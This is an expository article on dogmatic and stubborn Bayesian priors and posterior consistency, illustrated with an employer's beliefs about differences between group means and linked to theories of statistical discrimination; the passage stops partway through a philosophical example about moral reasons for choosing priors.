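# Dogmatic priors: when samples fail to correct beliefs about group means

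## How samples change a belief about group means

In Bayesian statistics, a dogmatic prior is a starting belief that gives zero probability to some of the values an unknown quantity could take. Bayesian statistics represents a belief as a set of probabilities and revises them by a fixed rule as evidence comes in. As the evidence grows, a belief that starts with every value possible usually converges on the truth, but one that starts by giving the true value zero probability never does, even if the rule is applied correctly.

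Employers, admissions officers, doctors and police officers hold beliefs about how groups differ on average in skill, health or rates of some crime, and those beliefs affect how they treat individuals. They regularly meet members of these groups, which often corrects mistaken beliefs. When a mistaken belief persists, they may hold it too firmly for the evidence to correct it, they may be misreading the sample, or the belief may determine whom they go on to meet.

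### One employer, two groups

Suppose an employer gives the same test to people from two groups, A and B. The group mean is the true average score over all members of a group, including the many who never take the test. The employer sees only the scores of the people she samples, and from these she has to judge the between-group difference δ (delta), which is the mean of B minus the mean of A. δ is −10 if members of B score ten points lower on average than members of A, and 0 if the group means are equal.

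Her prior is the set of probabilities she gives to the possible values of δ before she sees any scores. The likelihood is how probable the scores she then observes would be for each possible value of δ. Bayes' rule combines the two into the posterior, her probabilities after the sample:

posterior probability of a value ∝ prior probability of that value × likelihood of the sample at that value

The sign ∝ means "in proportion to"; a final rescaling makes the probabilities add up to one.

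Suppose the employer considers only two possible differences between the group means, 0 and −10, and individual scores within each group have a standard deviation of 15. She tests 100 people from each group and the two averages come out equal. With samples of that size, the observed difference typically differs from the true one by about 2.1 points by chance, so equal averages are about 67,000 times more likely if the true difference is 0 than if it is −10. If she had started out a thousand to one in favour of −10, she would now be about 67 to one in favour of 0. With ten people from each group, the factor would have been only about three. But if she had started by giving 0 a probability of zero, the sample would have changed nothing, because zero times 67,000 is still zero.

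### Ordinary, stubborn and dogmatic priors

A realistic employer spreads her belief over a whole range of differences. The convenient choice is a normal distribution, the bell curve, with its centre at her best guess m and a standard deviation τ (tau) that expresses how unsure she is. Let σ (sigma) be the standard deviation of individual scores, which she knows, and let her sample n people from each group. She has no separate opinion about the general level of scores. The difference d that she observes then follows a bell curve around the true δ with variance 2σ²/n, where the 2 arises because both averages carry sampling error. Multiplying prior by likelihood gives

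exp[−(δ − m)² / 2τ²] × exp[−(d − δ)² / (4σ²/n)]

Both exponents are quadratic in δ, so their sum is quadratic too, and the product is another bell curve. Its centre and width follow from collecting the terms in δ² and in δ. They are easiest to write in terms of precision, which is one divided by the variance:

posterior precision = 1/τ² + n/2σ²

posterior mean = (m × 1/τ² + d × n/2σ²) / (1/τ² + n/2σ²)

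The posterior mean is thus an average of her prior guess and the observed difference, weighted by their precisions. The prior's precision is fixed, while the sample's grows with every person she tests. The online textbook Bayes Rules!, in the chapter *Conjugate Families*, applies the same formula to the mean of a single group, using the volume of the hippocampus, a part of the brain, in 25 American football players with a history of concussion. The prior guess was 6.5 cubic centimetres with a standard deviation of 0.4, and the sample averaged 5.735. The posterior mean was 5.78, with 94% of the weight on the data.

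Suppose individual scores have a standard deviation of 15, so 2σ² is 450. The two groups have equal true means, and to exclude sampling error, the observed difference is exactly 0 at every sample size. The employer's prior for the difference has a mean of −10 and a standard deviation of 5. Her prior precision is 1/25, or 18/450, and the precision of a sample of n people from each group is n/450, so her posterior mean is −10 × 18/(n + 18). After 100 people from each group she estimates the difference at −1.5, and after 1,000 at −0.2. A second employer has the same best guess but a standard deviation of 0.5. Her prior precision is 4, or 1,800/450, so her posterior mean is −10 × 1,800/(n + 1,800). A third has a standard deviation of 0, so she is certain that the difference is −10.

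| Prior for the difference (best guess −10) | After 100 per group | After 1,000 per group | After 10,000 per group | Sample per group that brings the mean to −1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary: standard deviation 5 | −1.5 | −0.2 | −0.02 | 162 |
| Stubborn: standard deviation 0.5 | −9.5 | −6.4 | −1.5 | 16,200 |
| Dogmatic: standard deviation 0 | −10 | −10 | −10 | none |

The dogmatic employer differs from the other two in the support of her prior. The support is the set of values for which every surrounding interval, however small, has positive prior probability. The definition uses intervals because a prior spread over a continuous scale gives every exact value probability zero. The support of the bell curve with standard deviation 0.5 is the whole number line. The curve is about 10⁸⁷ times lower at 0 than at its peak, but every interval around 0 still has positive probability. The certain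 employer's support is the single point −10.

Statisticians call a procedure consistent if, as the sample grows without limit, the posterior probability outside any margin around the true value, however narrow, shrinks towards zero. Updating is consistent for both the ordinary and the stubborn employer, because each posterior mean goes to 0, the true value, and the posterior variances, 450/(n + 18) and 450/(n + 1,800) respectively, also go to 0. But a consistent procedure can converge slowly, and the belief can still be badly wrong at large sample sizes. After 1,000 people per group, the stubborn employer's posterior has a mean of −6.4 and a standard deviation of 0.4. She is slightly surer than at the start, but the true value is sixteen standard deviations from her best guess.

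Beliefs about group means change slowly partly because the prior is a normal distribution. In the normal update, the weight on the prior mean depends only on the precisions and the sample size, not on how far the sample mean is from the prior mean. If the prior has thicker tails, and so gives more probability to values far from its centre, it takes much less data to override it when the data fall far from that centre.

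### Proportions and pseudo-observations

Many beliefs about groups concern a proportion: the share of members who hold a degree, or default on a loan. This is also a group mean, the average of a quantity that is 1 for members who have the trait and 0 for the rest. The usual prior for an unknown proportion is the beta distribution, which has two parameters, a and b, and a mean of a/(a + b). The update could hardly be simpler. If y members of a sample of n have the trait, a becomes a + y and b becomes b + n − y. The posterior mean is

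(a + y)/(a + b + n)

which is again a weighted average, with weight (a + b)/(a + b + n) on the prior mean and n/(a + b + n) on the share observed.

The two parameters therefore behave exactly like counts of people already seen, often called pseudo-observations. Babic and Johnson King (2019) explain the idea in *Moral Obligation and Epistemic Risk* with a coin of unknown bias. A person who finds every bias equally likely has the prior of someone who has seen one head and one tail. A person who suspects a lean towards heads might have the prior of someone who has seen seven heads and three tails. If both then see five heads in eight tosses, the first person's estimate of the chance of heads rises from 0.5 to 6/10, and the second's falls from 0.7 to 12/18, or about 0.67, which brings the two estimates closer together.

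The same counting works in the normal model, but in a different unit. Cook (2026) points out in *Posterior mean* that the weights are precisions (reciprocals of the variance) in the normal model and sample sizes in the beta model. Multiplying the employer's prior precision by 450 converts it to a sample size, which makes the ordinary prior equivalent to 18 people from each group and the stubborn one equivalent to 1,800. Strimmer Lab's *Bayesian learning in practise* likewise describes a prior as having the effect of added data, though no data are actually added.

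Pseudo-observations also show when stubbornness is reasonable. An employer who has tested 1,800 people from each group and found a gap of ten points should revise her belief slowly when the next hundred show no gap. An employer who holds the same prior but has tested nobody is acting as if she had. The formula treats both employers the same, although only the first has data to justify her prior. A dogmatic prior cannot come from sampling. If the initial prior is open, a finite sample of scores always leaves some variance, and a finite sample of yes-or-no cases never rules out any proportion strictly between 0 and 1.

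Another example from Bayes Rules!, in *Balance and Sequentiality in Bayesian Analyses*, shows how far ordinary priors converge. Three friends disagree about the share of recent films that pass the Bechdel test, a minimal standard for the presence of women in a story. Their priors have means of 31%, 50% and 93%. The 93% prior carries as much weight as a sample of fifteen films, fourteen of which passed. In a sample of 99 films, 46 pass, and the formula gives posterior means of 44%, 47% and 53%. The gap between the highest and lowest means shrinks from 62 points to about eight.

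The same chapter contains a dogmatic prior that is less extreme than certainty about a single number. The example uses Stanley Milgram's obedience experiment, in which 26 of 40 participants delivered what they took to be a severe electric shock to another person. A fictional psychologist expects few people to obey and starts with one pseudo-observation of obedience against ten of refusal, a mean of 9%. The 40 results take her to 27 against 24, or 53%. She would reach the same belief if she updated day by day, with the days in any order. A second researcher, convinced of human goodness, regards every rate of obedience from 0 to 25% as equally likely and anything above 25% as impossible. When he learns that eight of the first ten participants obeyed, the mean of his belief rises from 12.5% to about 22%. But his belief becomes concentrated just below 25% and cannot go higher, "not even if they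 collect data on a billion subjects". The textbook's term for this prior is "stubborn", but in the terms used here it is dogmatic because it excludes some values entirely. The textbook's remedy is to give every possible value some probability, however small, which statisticians call Cromwell's rule.

The researcher's case shows that dogmatism can be hard to detect from the outside. He responds to evidence and grows more confident as it comes in, so for a while he looks like anyone else learning from a sample.

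### What it takes for a belief to reach the truth

In a problem like the employer's, with a handful of unknown means, the belief approaches the truth as the samples grow if four conditions hold together. An open prior alone is not enough. Theorems on consistency give the exact statement.

1. The support of the prior contains the true value.
2. The quantity is identified: different values of it predict different data, so that an unlimited sample would pin it down.
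3. The likelihood is right, meaning that the data arise in the way the decision-maker supposes.
4. Samples keep arriving from every group.

The certain employer and the believer in human goodness do not meet the support condition. The stubborn employer does, but this helps little in practice because few firms will ever test 16,200 people from each group. The remaining conditions can fail for the ordinary employer, whose prior had a standard deviation of 5.

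Even a very large sample can fail to correct a belief if it does not identify the true difference between the groups. Suppose a separate examiner marks group B's papers too harshly or too kindly by a constant amount that the employer does not know. She thinks this bias is probably around 0, with a standard deviation of 5. However many papers she sees, she can learn only the sum of the true difference and the examiner's bias. Suppose that sum is exactly 0. A gap of −10 hidden by a lenient examiner fits the data as well as no gap and a fair examiner, and her prior allowed both. Her best guess becomes −5, with a standard deviation of about 3.5, and more papers will not change either number. Her reasoning is sound, and she remains uncertain because the data cannot separate the gap from the bias. Aigner and Cain (1977), in *Statistical Theories of Discrimination in Labor Markets*, mention a test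 that marks one group down by a constant and call the problem inconsequential, since one can add the constant back. That is correct if the employer knows the constant, but here she does not.

A wrong likelihood does more damage, because nothing in the posterior shows it. Suppose an agency sends the employer a random selection from group B but only the upper half of group A, while she believes that both selections are random. The average of the upper half of a normal distribution lies about 0.8 standard deviations above the mean, which is 12 points here. Although the groups are equal, her sample difference settles at −12, and her posterior concentrates there with a standard deviation that shrinks towards zero. Her prior did not rule out the true difference of 0, but each new batch of scores moved her further from it. Her model is misspecified, meaning that none of the hypotheses she considers,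 taken with its likelihood, describes how the data really arise. Some errors in the likelihood only slow her learning. If her only error were to believe that individual scores had a standard deviation of 30 instead of 15, her prior would count for 72 people per group instead of 18, and she would still arrive at 0, but later.

Finally, the employer may stop sampling one of the groups. When the groups differ in sample size, the variance of the observed difference is σ²/n_A + σ²/n_B. Suppose she tests ten people from B, finds that their average equals that of group A, and afterwards tests only people from A. B's part of the variance stays at 225/10 = 22.5, so her posterior mean approaches −4.7 and goes no further, however many people from A she tests. In this example she stopped testing B for no reason. Under selective sampling, her present belief determines which groups she observes next, so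 a low opinion of a group can prevent her from collecting the samples that would correct it.

### From the group to one member

A belief about a group's mean informs predictions about individual members but differs from them. If a person's belief about the share of members with some trait has a mean of 30%, then her probability that the next member she meets has the trait, knowing nothing else about that member, is 30%. Babic and Johnson King use this rule for both the coin and people. For a test score, the expected score for an individual is also the mean of the belief about the group mean, but the individual's score is more uncertain. An unlimited sample can remove the employer's uncertainty about the group mean, but individual scores will still vary around it with a standard deviation of 15. Even if group B's mean really were 10 points below group A's, a randomly chosen member of B would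 outscore a randomly chosen member of A about 32% of the time.

Usually an employer knows something about the individual too. Suppose she cares about skill, and the test measures skill with some error. Her best prediction for an applicant is then

reliability × test score + (1 − reliability) × group mean

where the reliability is the variance of skill within the group divided by the sum of that variance and the variance of the test's error. This is the normal update once more. What she believes about the group now acts as the prior for the individual, and the applicant's score is a sample of one. Suppose skill and test error both have a standard deviation of 15, so that the reliability is one half, and two applicants each score 110. If she takes the mean of A to be 100 and that of B to be 90, she predicts 105 for the applicant from A and 100 for the applicant from B. With a better test, whose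 error has a standard deviation of 5, the predictions are 109 and 108. Good information about individuals makes a belief about their group matter less, whether or not that belief is true.

Economists came to the subject through this formula. Edmund Phelps set out a version of it in 1972 in "The Statistical Theory of Racism and Sexism", and Kenneth Arrow followed in 1973 with "The Theory of Discrimination". Their theories explain discrimination without assuming that employers dislike a group, as Gary Becker's 1957 account, the leading one until then, had done. The survey *Theories of Statistical Discrimination and Affirmative Action* (Fang and Moro, 2010) defines statistical discrimination as the use of observable characteristics, such as race or sex, as a proxy for characteristics the decision-maker cares about but cannot observe.

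Phelps's model takes the group difference as given, and employers take account of it. In the line of work that began with Arrow, the groups start out alike, but employers expect fewer skilled workers in one of them. They therefore reward its members less readily for acquiring skills, and fewer of its members then acquire them. Borjas and Goldberg's *Biased Screening and Discrimination in the Labor Market* summarises Arrow's result as wage gaps that may arise between equally productive workers when screening is costly and prior expectations differ by group. A larger sample, the remedy discussed so far, would confirm a belief of Arrow's kind, because employers' expectations helped to make it true.

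Both traditions assume that employers have the group means right. Onuchic (2023), in *Recent Contributions to Theories of Discrimination*, calls this assumption a common feature of the standard models and describes work on mistaken beliefs as being in its early stages. Bohren, Haggag and colleagues (2019), in *Inaccurate Statistical Discrimination*, reviewed the empirical papers on discrimination that economists published from 1990 to 2018 and found that fewer than 7% considered inaccurate beliefs.

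Aigner and Cain argued that employers' mistaken beliefs about equal groups will not persist. An employer who wrongly thinks that group A is more productive than group B will overpay A's members relative to B's, and competitors without the error will take her business. This argument is about which firms survive, and it does not show that any employer learns. It also depends on two conditions stated in the paper. Some current or potential competitor must be less mistaken than the rest, and neither group may be completely isolated from employers. The second condition is close to the requirement that samples keep arriving from every group.

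If the mistake persists, Phelps's formula gives the size of the harm. In *Misperception and informativeness in statistical discrimination*, a 2025 theoretical paper, a worker's pay depends on what firms believe about the group, while the average over workers also depends on what the group is really like. Suppose both groups have a true mean of 100, the employer believes the mean of B is 90, and the test has a reliability of 0.5. Members of A then earn 100 on average and members of B earn 95. Raising the reliability to 0.9 cuts the shortfall to one point, and only a perfect test or a corrected belief removes it.

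## A prior that leaves out the true difference

It is easier to imagine an employer who is sure that group B scores lower than group A on average, but unsure by how much, than one who is certain that the gap is exactly ten points. Suppose the first employer finds every difference between −20 and −5 equally likely and rules out all others. This flat prior has a mean of −12.5 and a standard deviation of 4.3. A few hundred tests could correct the ordinary employer's belief in a ten-point gap, and that employer started with a standard deviation of 5, so the two look about equally uncertain. But the groups in fact have equal means, and the flat prior gives no probability to a difference of 0.

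As before, individual scores have a standard deviation of 15, she tests n people from each group, and the observed difference is exactly 0 at every sample size.

### Why zero stays zero

To find the probability of a whole range of values, Bayes' rule adds up prior times likelihood over that range and divides by the same sum over all values:

posterior probability of a range = (sum of prior × likelihood over the range) / (sum of prior × likelihood over all values)

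On a continuous scale the sums are integrals. The prior is zero everywhere above −5, the range that contains the true difference, so the product of prior and likelihood is zero there and so is its integral. The denominator is positive because a bell curve gives every observed difference a positive density, however small. The posterior probability of the range is therefore zero. That posterior is the prior for the next sample, so the range still has zero probability after every later sample.

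The result holds even if the distributions are not bell curves. Before she sees any scores, the employer can work out the posterior each possible sample would give her. The average of these posteriors, weighted by how probable she thinks each sample is, must equal her prior, since otherwise she would already expect to change her mind in a particular direction. If her prior probability for a range is zero, this average is zero. Probabilities cannot be negative, so every posterior in the average must also be zero, except after samples she thought had no chance of occurring.

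Without the restriction, a flat prior would have given her a bell curve centred on the observed difference of 0, with a standard deviation of √(450/n). The restriction removes everything above −5 and below −20 and scales up the rest so that its total probability is 1. After 100 people from each group, the range she allows contains about 0.9% of the original curve. Most of that 0.9% is close to −5, where the remaining part of the curve is highest.

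| People per group | Flat prior on −20 to −5: mean | Standard deviation | Ordinary prior: mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −12.5 | 4.3 | −10 | 5 |
| 10 | −8.8 | 3.1 | −6.4 | 4.0 |
| 100 | −5.7 | 0.66 | −1.5 | 2.0 |
| 1,000 | −5.1 | 0.09 | −0.2 | 0.66 |
| 10,000 | −5.01 | 0.009 | −0.02 | 0.21 |

The evidence cuts her error from 12.5 points to about 5, but it also makes her far more certain than the ordinary employer, who is right. This happens because of the shape of the likelihood curve just below −5. If the difference is −5 − x, the likelihood is exp[−n(5 + x)²/900]. For small x this falls off like exp(−nx/90), an exponential distribution with a standard deviation of 90/n. Her uncertainty therefore shrinks in proportion to 1/n, while the ordinary employer's shrinks only in proportion to 1/√n.

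Her explanation of the data requires less likely luck as the sample grows. If both groups average 100, she concludes that the true mean is about 102.5 for A and 97.5 for B, and that A's members were unlucky on the test and B's were lucky. If the true difference were −5, as she believes, luck on that scale would occur in about one in 20 trillion samples of 1,000 people from each group. This does not weaken her belief, because Bayes' rule only compares the permitted values with one another, and a sample that is very improbable under all of them still favours the value that makes it least improbable.

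The textbook *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022) describes the same effect in a simpler setting. An observer is certain that a signal will be "a" with probability, say, 70% in one state of the world and 30% in the other. If every signal he sees is "a", he grows more confident in the first state, even though the sequence becomes less and less probable under his assumptions. He also keeps predicting that 30% of future signals will be "b". Similarly, the employer forecasts a five-point gap in the next batch of scores, no matter how many batches have come without one.

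### Where the belief settles

The choice of a flat prior has little to do with the end point of −5. Berk (1966), in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*, worked out where a posterior goes when none of the permitted hypotheses is true. The answer depends on a measure of how badly a hypothesis fits the data, the Kullback–Leibler divergence. If outcomes y really occur with probabilities p(y), and a hypothesis gives them probabilities q(y), the divergence of the hypothesis from the truth is

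D(p‖q) = Σ p(y) log[p(y)/q(y)]

This is the average, over the true distribution, of the logarithm of the ratio of each outcome's true probability to its probability under the hypothesis. It is zero if the two distributions are the same and positive otherwise. It is infinite if the hypothesis assigns zero probability to something that has a positive true probability.

For two normal distributions with the same variance σ² and means μ₁ (the truth) and μ₂ (the hypothesis), the logarithm of the ratio at a score y is [(y − μ₂)² − (y − μ₁)²]/2σ². Averaged over scores from the true distribution, the first square comes to σ² + (μ₁ − μ₂)² and the second to σ², which leaves

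D = (μ₁ − μ₂)²/2σ²

If the hypothesis also has a different variance, σ₂² instead of σ₁², the divergence is

D = log(σ₂/σ₁) + [σ₁² + (μ₁ − μ₂)²]/2σ₂² − ½

To see why this quantity decides the outcome, compare two permitted values, a and b. The posterior odds of a against b are the prior odds multiplied by one likelihood ratio for each observation. The logarithm of that product is a sum, and by the law of large numbers the average term in the sum approaches the divergence of b minus the divergence of a. For large n, therefore,

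posterior odds of a against b ≈ prior odds × exp(n × [D(b) − D(a)])

*Information and Learning in Economic Theory* gives this derivation. Any gap between the two divergences makes the likelihood ratio grow exponentially with the sample size, so it eventually outweighs the fixed prior odds.

In the employer's case, each observation is a pair of people, one from each group. The difference between their scores has variance 450, so a hypothesised difference δ has a divergence of δ²/900 from the true difference of 0. The divergence is 0.028 for −5 and 0.111 for −10. After 100 pairs, the data favour −5 over −10 by a factor of exp(100 × 0.083), or about 4,200, and the factor grows with more data. If her prior had allowed 0, the data would have favoured it over both, because its divergence is zero.

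Berk's theorem makes this general. In the simplest version, the prior's support contains finitely many hypotheses, and as the sample grows, the posterior probability of those with the smallest divergence from the truth goes to one. The limit does not depend on how the prior distributes its weight within the support. An employer who permits the same range but thinks −15 by far the most likely value also ends at −5, but needs a larger sample to get there. Berk (1970), in *Consistency a Posteriori*, gave conditions under which the posterior collapses to a single point, and showed that exponential models, which include the normal distribution, behave well in this respect. *Misspecification in infinite-dimensional Bayesian statistics* extends the result to models with infinitely many unknowns.

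The divergence between two bell curves of equal width depends only on the distance between their means, so the employer's belief converges to the permitted value nearest the truth. Her final error is the distance between that value and the truth, and the harm is proportional to it. If the true difference were −7.3, she would learn it. If it were −4.9, she would end at −5, and the mistake would do little harm.

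With proportions, the value with the smallest Kullback–Leibler divergence from the truth need not be the nearest numerically. Suppose a lender is sure that the share of a group who default on their loans is either 1% or 25%, and the true share is 10%. Numerically, 1% is nearer, but its divergence from the truth is 0.144, while that of 25% is only 0.072, because each default is 25 times as probable if the share is 25%. If ten of 100 borrowers default, the likelihood ratio is about 1,300 to one in favour of 25%.

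Two permitted values can also be equally close to the true difference. Suppose another employer is sure that the groups differ by at least five points but has no view about which is ahead, so she permits −20 to −5 and 5 to 20. The true difference is still 0, but the observed difference d now varies by chance, as it would in practice. Her odds that B is ahead rather than A are roughly exp(nd/45). After 1,000 people from each group, d is typically about 0.67 away from 0, which makes the odds about three million to one in favor of whichever group happens to have done better. She is practically certain of a gap whose direction came from sampling error. As more scores come in, the sum nd crosses zero again and again, at longer and longer intervals, so every so often she changes sides completely. Berk allowed for several closest values and gave an example in which the posterior never settles into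 a fixed distribution over them.

So far the employer has known the spread of individual scores. If she has to estimate it too, she can also explain the misfit between her beliefs and the scores as extra noise. Heidhues, Kőszegi and Strack (2019), in *Overconfidence and Prejudice*, apply Berk's theorem to a person with a fixed and mistaken belief about the mean of normally distributed signals. In the long run, that person overestimates the variance by the square of the error in the mean. The employer ends up with each group mean wrong by 2.5 points, which adds 6.25 to a true variance of 225. She would put the standard deviation at 15.2 instead of 15, and such a small difference would hardly make her suspect her belief about the groups.

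All this assumes that the learner's actions don't affect the data. *Singular Equilibrium and Selection of Narratives* (2026), a theoretical paper that calls Berk's theorem a central tool in the economics of learning, states the theorem with that restriction. The assumption fails for an employer whose beliefs determine whom she tests.

### An exact value and its neighbourhood

The employer can learn that the difference is −7.3 but not that it is 0, even though the flat prior on −20 to −5, like any continuous prior, gives probability zero to every exact value. The rule that zero probability stays zero can therefore seem to rule out learning either value.

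The two cases differ in the prior probability of nearby values. The range from −7.8 to −6.8 has a prior probability of 1/15, and narrower ranges around −7.3 have smaller but still positive probabilities. The data can increase all of these probabilities. The range from −0.5 to 0.5 has probability zero, as does every other range around 0 that does not reach −5.

If she had instead permitted every difference from −20 to 5, the exact value 0 would still have probability zero before and after any sample. But the range within half a point of 0 would start with a probability of 4%, rising to 19% after sampling 100 people from each group, 54% after 1,000 and 98% after 10,000. Consistency requires only that the probability of any such range around the true difference approach 100% as the samples grow.

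The end point −5 is also in the support because every interval around it contains some permitted values, even though those values all lie on one side of it.

### Certainty that the groups are equal

A prior can also leave out the true difference by understating it. Suppose an employer is certain that the two groups have equal means, and the true difference is −3. The support of her prior is the single point 0. After she samples 10,000 people from each group, the observed difference is about −3, roughly fourteen times its standard error, and she still attributes all of it to chance. Formally, she is in the same position as the employer who was certain of −10, although her error is smaller and many people would think her belief more decent.

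Samples can still correct a belief that the groups are probably equal. Suppose a colleague puts half of his prior probability on exact equality and spreads the other half over a bell curve centred on 0 with a standard deviation of 5. This prior gives one exact value positive probability, but its support is the whole number line. If the true difference is −3 and the sample shows exactly that, his probability for equality is 52% after 100 people from each group, 4% after 500 and about one in 2,500 after 1,000.

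If the groups are in fact equal, his beliefs move the other way from the same prior, though more slowly. His probability for exact equality rises to 72% after he samples 100 people from each group, 88% after 1,000 and 96% after 10,000. It rises slowly because the spread-out half of his prior includes very small differences, which predict nearly the same scores as no difference.

He could put much more probability on equality and still learn from the data. If he put 99.9% on exact equality and 0.1% on the bell curve, a sample of 1,000 from each group that showed a difference of −3 would bring his probability for equality down to 29%. Larger samples will overcome that prior, but no sample can overcome one that puts 100% on equality.

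### What the convergence theorems guarantee

Joseph Doob published the oldest general theorem on consistency in 1949. *A detailed treatment of Doob's theorem* (Miller, 2018) gives a full statement and proof. Suppose the unknown is identified and the observations are independent draws from the distribution belonging to the true value. Then the prior gives probability one to a set of values such that, if the truth lies in the set, the posterior concentrates around the truth with probability one. The main idea of the proof is that an infinite sample reveals how often every kind of outcome occurs, these frequencies determine the unknown value, and the posterior must approach whatever an infinite sample would reveal.

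The weakness of Doob's theorem is that it guarantees learning only with prior probability one. For the employer with the flat prior, the guarantee covers only values from −20 to −5, and the true value is 0. She cannot see this as a risk, because her prior gives values outside that range no chance of being true. The theorem gives every Bayesian whose model identifies the unknown, however dogmatic, good reason, given her own beliefs, to expect that she will find the truth.

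Critics have objected that a prior with all its mass on one point meets the conditions of Doob's theorem, yet its posterior cannot converge to any other true value. Miller blames the prior, since if there are finitely many unknowns and the prior is positive everywhere, the values where convergence fails form a set of zero length or volume. He concedes that the theorem does not show whether a particular value is in that set. *Posterior Consistency in Parametric Models via a Tighter Notion of Identifiability* (2025) makes the same criticism and adds that the theorem does not show how large the set is.

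Lorraine Schwartz's 1965 theorem removes that uncertainty by giving conditions under which the posterior concentrates on a particular true value. *On the frequentist validity of Bayesian limits* (Kleijn, 2016) states two conditions. First, there must be statistical tests that separate the truth from everything outside a given neighbourhood of it, with error rates that go to zero as the sample grows. Second, for any limit, however small, the prior must give positive probability to the set of hypotheses whose Kullback–Leibler divergence from the truth is below that limit.

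Both conditions are easy to check for the employer. When the true difference is 0, a divergence below 0.001 means δ²/900 < 0.001, so δ is within 0.95 of 0. Values close in Schwartz's sense are therefore also close on the ordinary scale, and vice versa, so any prior with the truth in its support passes. The prior on −20 to −5 fails because even its closest value, −5, has a divergence of about 0.028. Schwartz's condition is sufficient but not necessary. Kleijn describes a model in which scores fill an interval of known width and unknown position. The divergence between any two positions is infinite because each allows scores that the other rules out, so no prior can satisfy the condition, but the posterior still concentrates around the true position.

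In 1962 David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved a theorem about when two people come to agree with each other, rather than with the truth. If neither rules out anything that the other allows, then as they watch the same data, the probabilities they give to any future event become almost the same, with probability one. Here too, "probability one" is according to their own beliefs. Two employers who spread their priors differently over −20 to −5 satisfy the condition, but if the true difference is 0, their agreement follows from Berk's theorem instead, and they both wrongly settle on −5.

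The theorem is about forecasts. People who make the same forecasts may still explain the data differently, as two employers could if neither knows the examiner's bias.

When only one of the two employers is dogmatic, only she is certain that their forecasts will merge. Diaconis and Freedman (1986), in *On the Consistency of Bayes Estimates*, showed that, under mild conditions, a prior is consistent at every value exactly when any other Bayesian is sure that the forecasts of the two will merge. The ordinary employer's bell curve is consistent everywhere, so the employer with the flat prior is sure that her colleague's forecasts will merge with hers. The colleague thinks there is an 82% chance of this, which is the probability her bell curve gives to a difference between −20 and −5. If the true difference is 0, the forecasts never merge.

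### When full support is not enough

When there are infinitely many unknowns, a prior that excludes nothing can still lead to the wrong answer. David Freedman showed this in 1963 with what amounts to a die with infinitely many faces, numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, whose probabilities are all unknown. His prior gives positive probability to every neighbourhood of the true distribution, yet the posterior converges to a different distribution.

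Kleijn explains a related construction from Freedman's 1965 paper that is easier to follow. Its prior has the same form as the one that worked well for the equality of two groups. Half of the probability goes to a single distribution Q, which gives every face some chance but is not the truth. The other half goes to distributions that each make at least one face impossible. These can come as close as one likes to any distribution. For example, one can approximate the true distribution by removing a very rare face and giving its probability to the others. The prior therefore has full support. But the true die can land on every face, so each face eventually comes up and rules out every distribution that made it impossible. Freedman showed that, if the second half is chosen suitably, the data eventually rule out all of it, leaving all the posterior probability on Q.

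The failure occurs because each hypothesis that rules out a face has an infinite Kullback–Leibler divergence from the truth, however similar the two look on the ordinary measure. No hypothesis is therefore near the truth in Schwartz's sense. Freedman also proved that, in a topological sense, the posterior is consistent for only a negligible set of combinations of prior and truth. Berk's result is also limited. *On Posterior Concentration in Misspecified Models* (2013) gives two examples in which the closest available distribution lies in the prior's support, but further assumptions are still needed for the belief to settle there.

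Diaconis and Freedman report the Bayesian reaction to these priors as "Oh, nobody would ever use a prior like that", and answer with a prior that a practising statistician had proposed. It is for estimating the centre of a symmetric distribution of unknown shape, which is close to estimating a group mean when nobody knows how scores vary within the group. The prior for the centre is a bell curve. The prior for the shape is a Dirichlet prior, a standard way of spreading probability over all possible distributions. It is built around the Cauchy distribution, which resembles a bell curve with much thicker tails.

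For some true shapes with three humps, the resulting estimate in large samples lies close to some value γ about half of the time and close to −γ the other half, although the true centre is 0. This happens because the calculation behaves as if the scores followed a Cauchy distribution, and the Cauchy distributions that best fit such data lie to either side of the centre. The plain average of the scores would have converged to 0.

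Group means avoid this problem if they are few and the form of the distribution is known. An employer who compares two groups with normally distributed scores has two unknown means and perhaps one or two unknown spreads. Diaconis and Freedman, citing work by Freedman and Schwartz, report that in smooth problems with a finite number of unknowns, the posterior is consistent at a value if and only if that value lies in the prior's support. Normal distributions make no score impossible, so a hypothesis with nearly the right means and spreads also has a small divergence from the truth, and the gap that Freedman exploited does not arise. For a proportion, such as the share of a group who hold a degree, the employer need not assume a form, because each person either has the trait or does not.

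An employer can learn a group's true mean even if she is wrong about the shape of the distribution. Suppose she treats scores as normal with a fixed spread when they are actually skewed. The closest normal curve is the one whose mean minimises the average squared distance to the scores, and that mean is the true group mean. Her estimate therefore converges to the true mean as her sample grows, though her uncertainty about it may be too large or too small.

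A prior that excludes nothing offers less protection when there are many unknowns. An employer who sorts applicants by sex, age, region and schooling may have several hundred group means to estimate, with a handful of people in each group. If the number of groups is fixed and her prior excludes nothing, her beliefs will still converge to the truth as the sample from every group grows. But Diaconis and Freedman warn that in problems with many unknowns the data may overcome the prior only very slowly, and that details of the prior chosen for mathematical convenience can then determine what she believes.

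## The Gender Bias Study: a prior chosen for moral reasons

The priors discussed so far expressed what someone thought likely. Some philosophers argue that a person may also choose a prior because a mistaken belief would wrong the person it is about. Such a prior can be stubborn without being dogmatic if it leaves every value possible. How stubborn it must be depends on the evidence it is meant to withstand.

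### Gendler's conflict

The problem comes from Gendler (2011), *On the epistemic costs of implicit bias*, which begins with an exercise written for intelligence analysts. A pilot who identifies aircraft correctly 80% of the time reports an attack by a Cambodian jet, in an area where 85% of the jets are Vietnamese and 15% Cambodian. The chance that the jet was Cambodian is 41%, because out of every 100 jets he would call 29 Cambodian, and only 12 of those would be. Most people put the chance well above 50% because they ignore the base rate, which is how common a trait is in the group in question.

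The same reasoning applied to people gives uncomfortable results. In 1995 the historian John Hope Franklin gave a dinner at the Cosmos Club in Washington, the night before he received the Presidential Medal of Freedom. A woman handed him her coat check and ordered him to bring her coat. Franklin was one of the club's very few black members, and nearly all of its many attendants were black, so the base rate favoured her guess. (It was not her only evidence. Franklin wore a suit, and the attendants wore uniforms.)

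Gendler concludes that people who reject their society's racial categories must either ignore such base rates or use mental effort to control the associations that come with them. She argues that as long as crime rates differ between racial groups, a perfectly rational person will treat their members differently. Living in such a society therefore "appears to make it impossible to be both rational and equitable".

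### Mary

Babic and Johnson King reply with an example they call the Gender Bias Study. A newspaper reader who knows nothing about the subject reads about a competent study of 500 men and 500 women employed at universities. Of the women, 30% are faculty and 70% are administrative assistants, and the shares are reversed for the men. She then meets a new neighbour, Mary, who is about to start work at the local university but does not say what her job is. If Gendler is right, the reader is rationally required to think Mary is 70% likely to be an assistant, but something seems morally wrong with assuming this.

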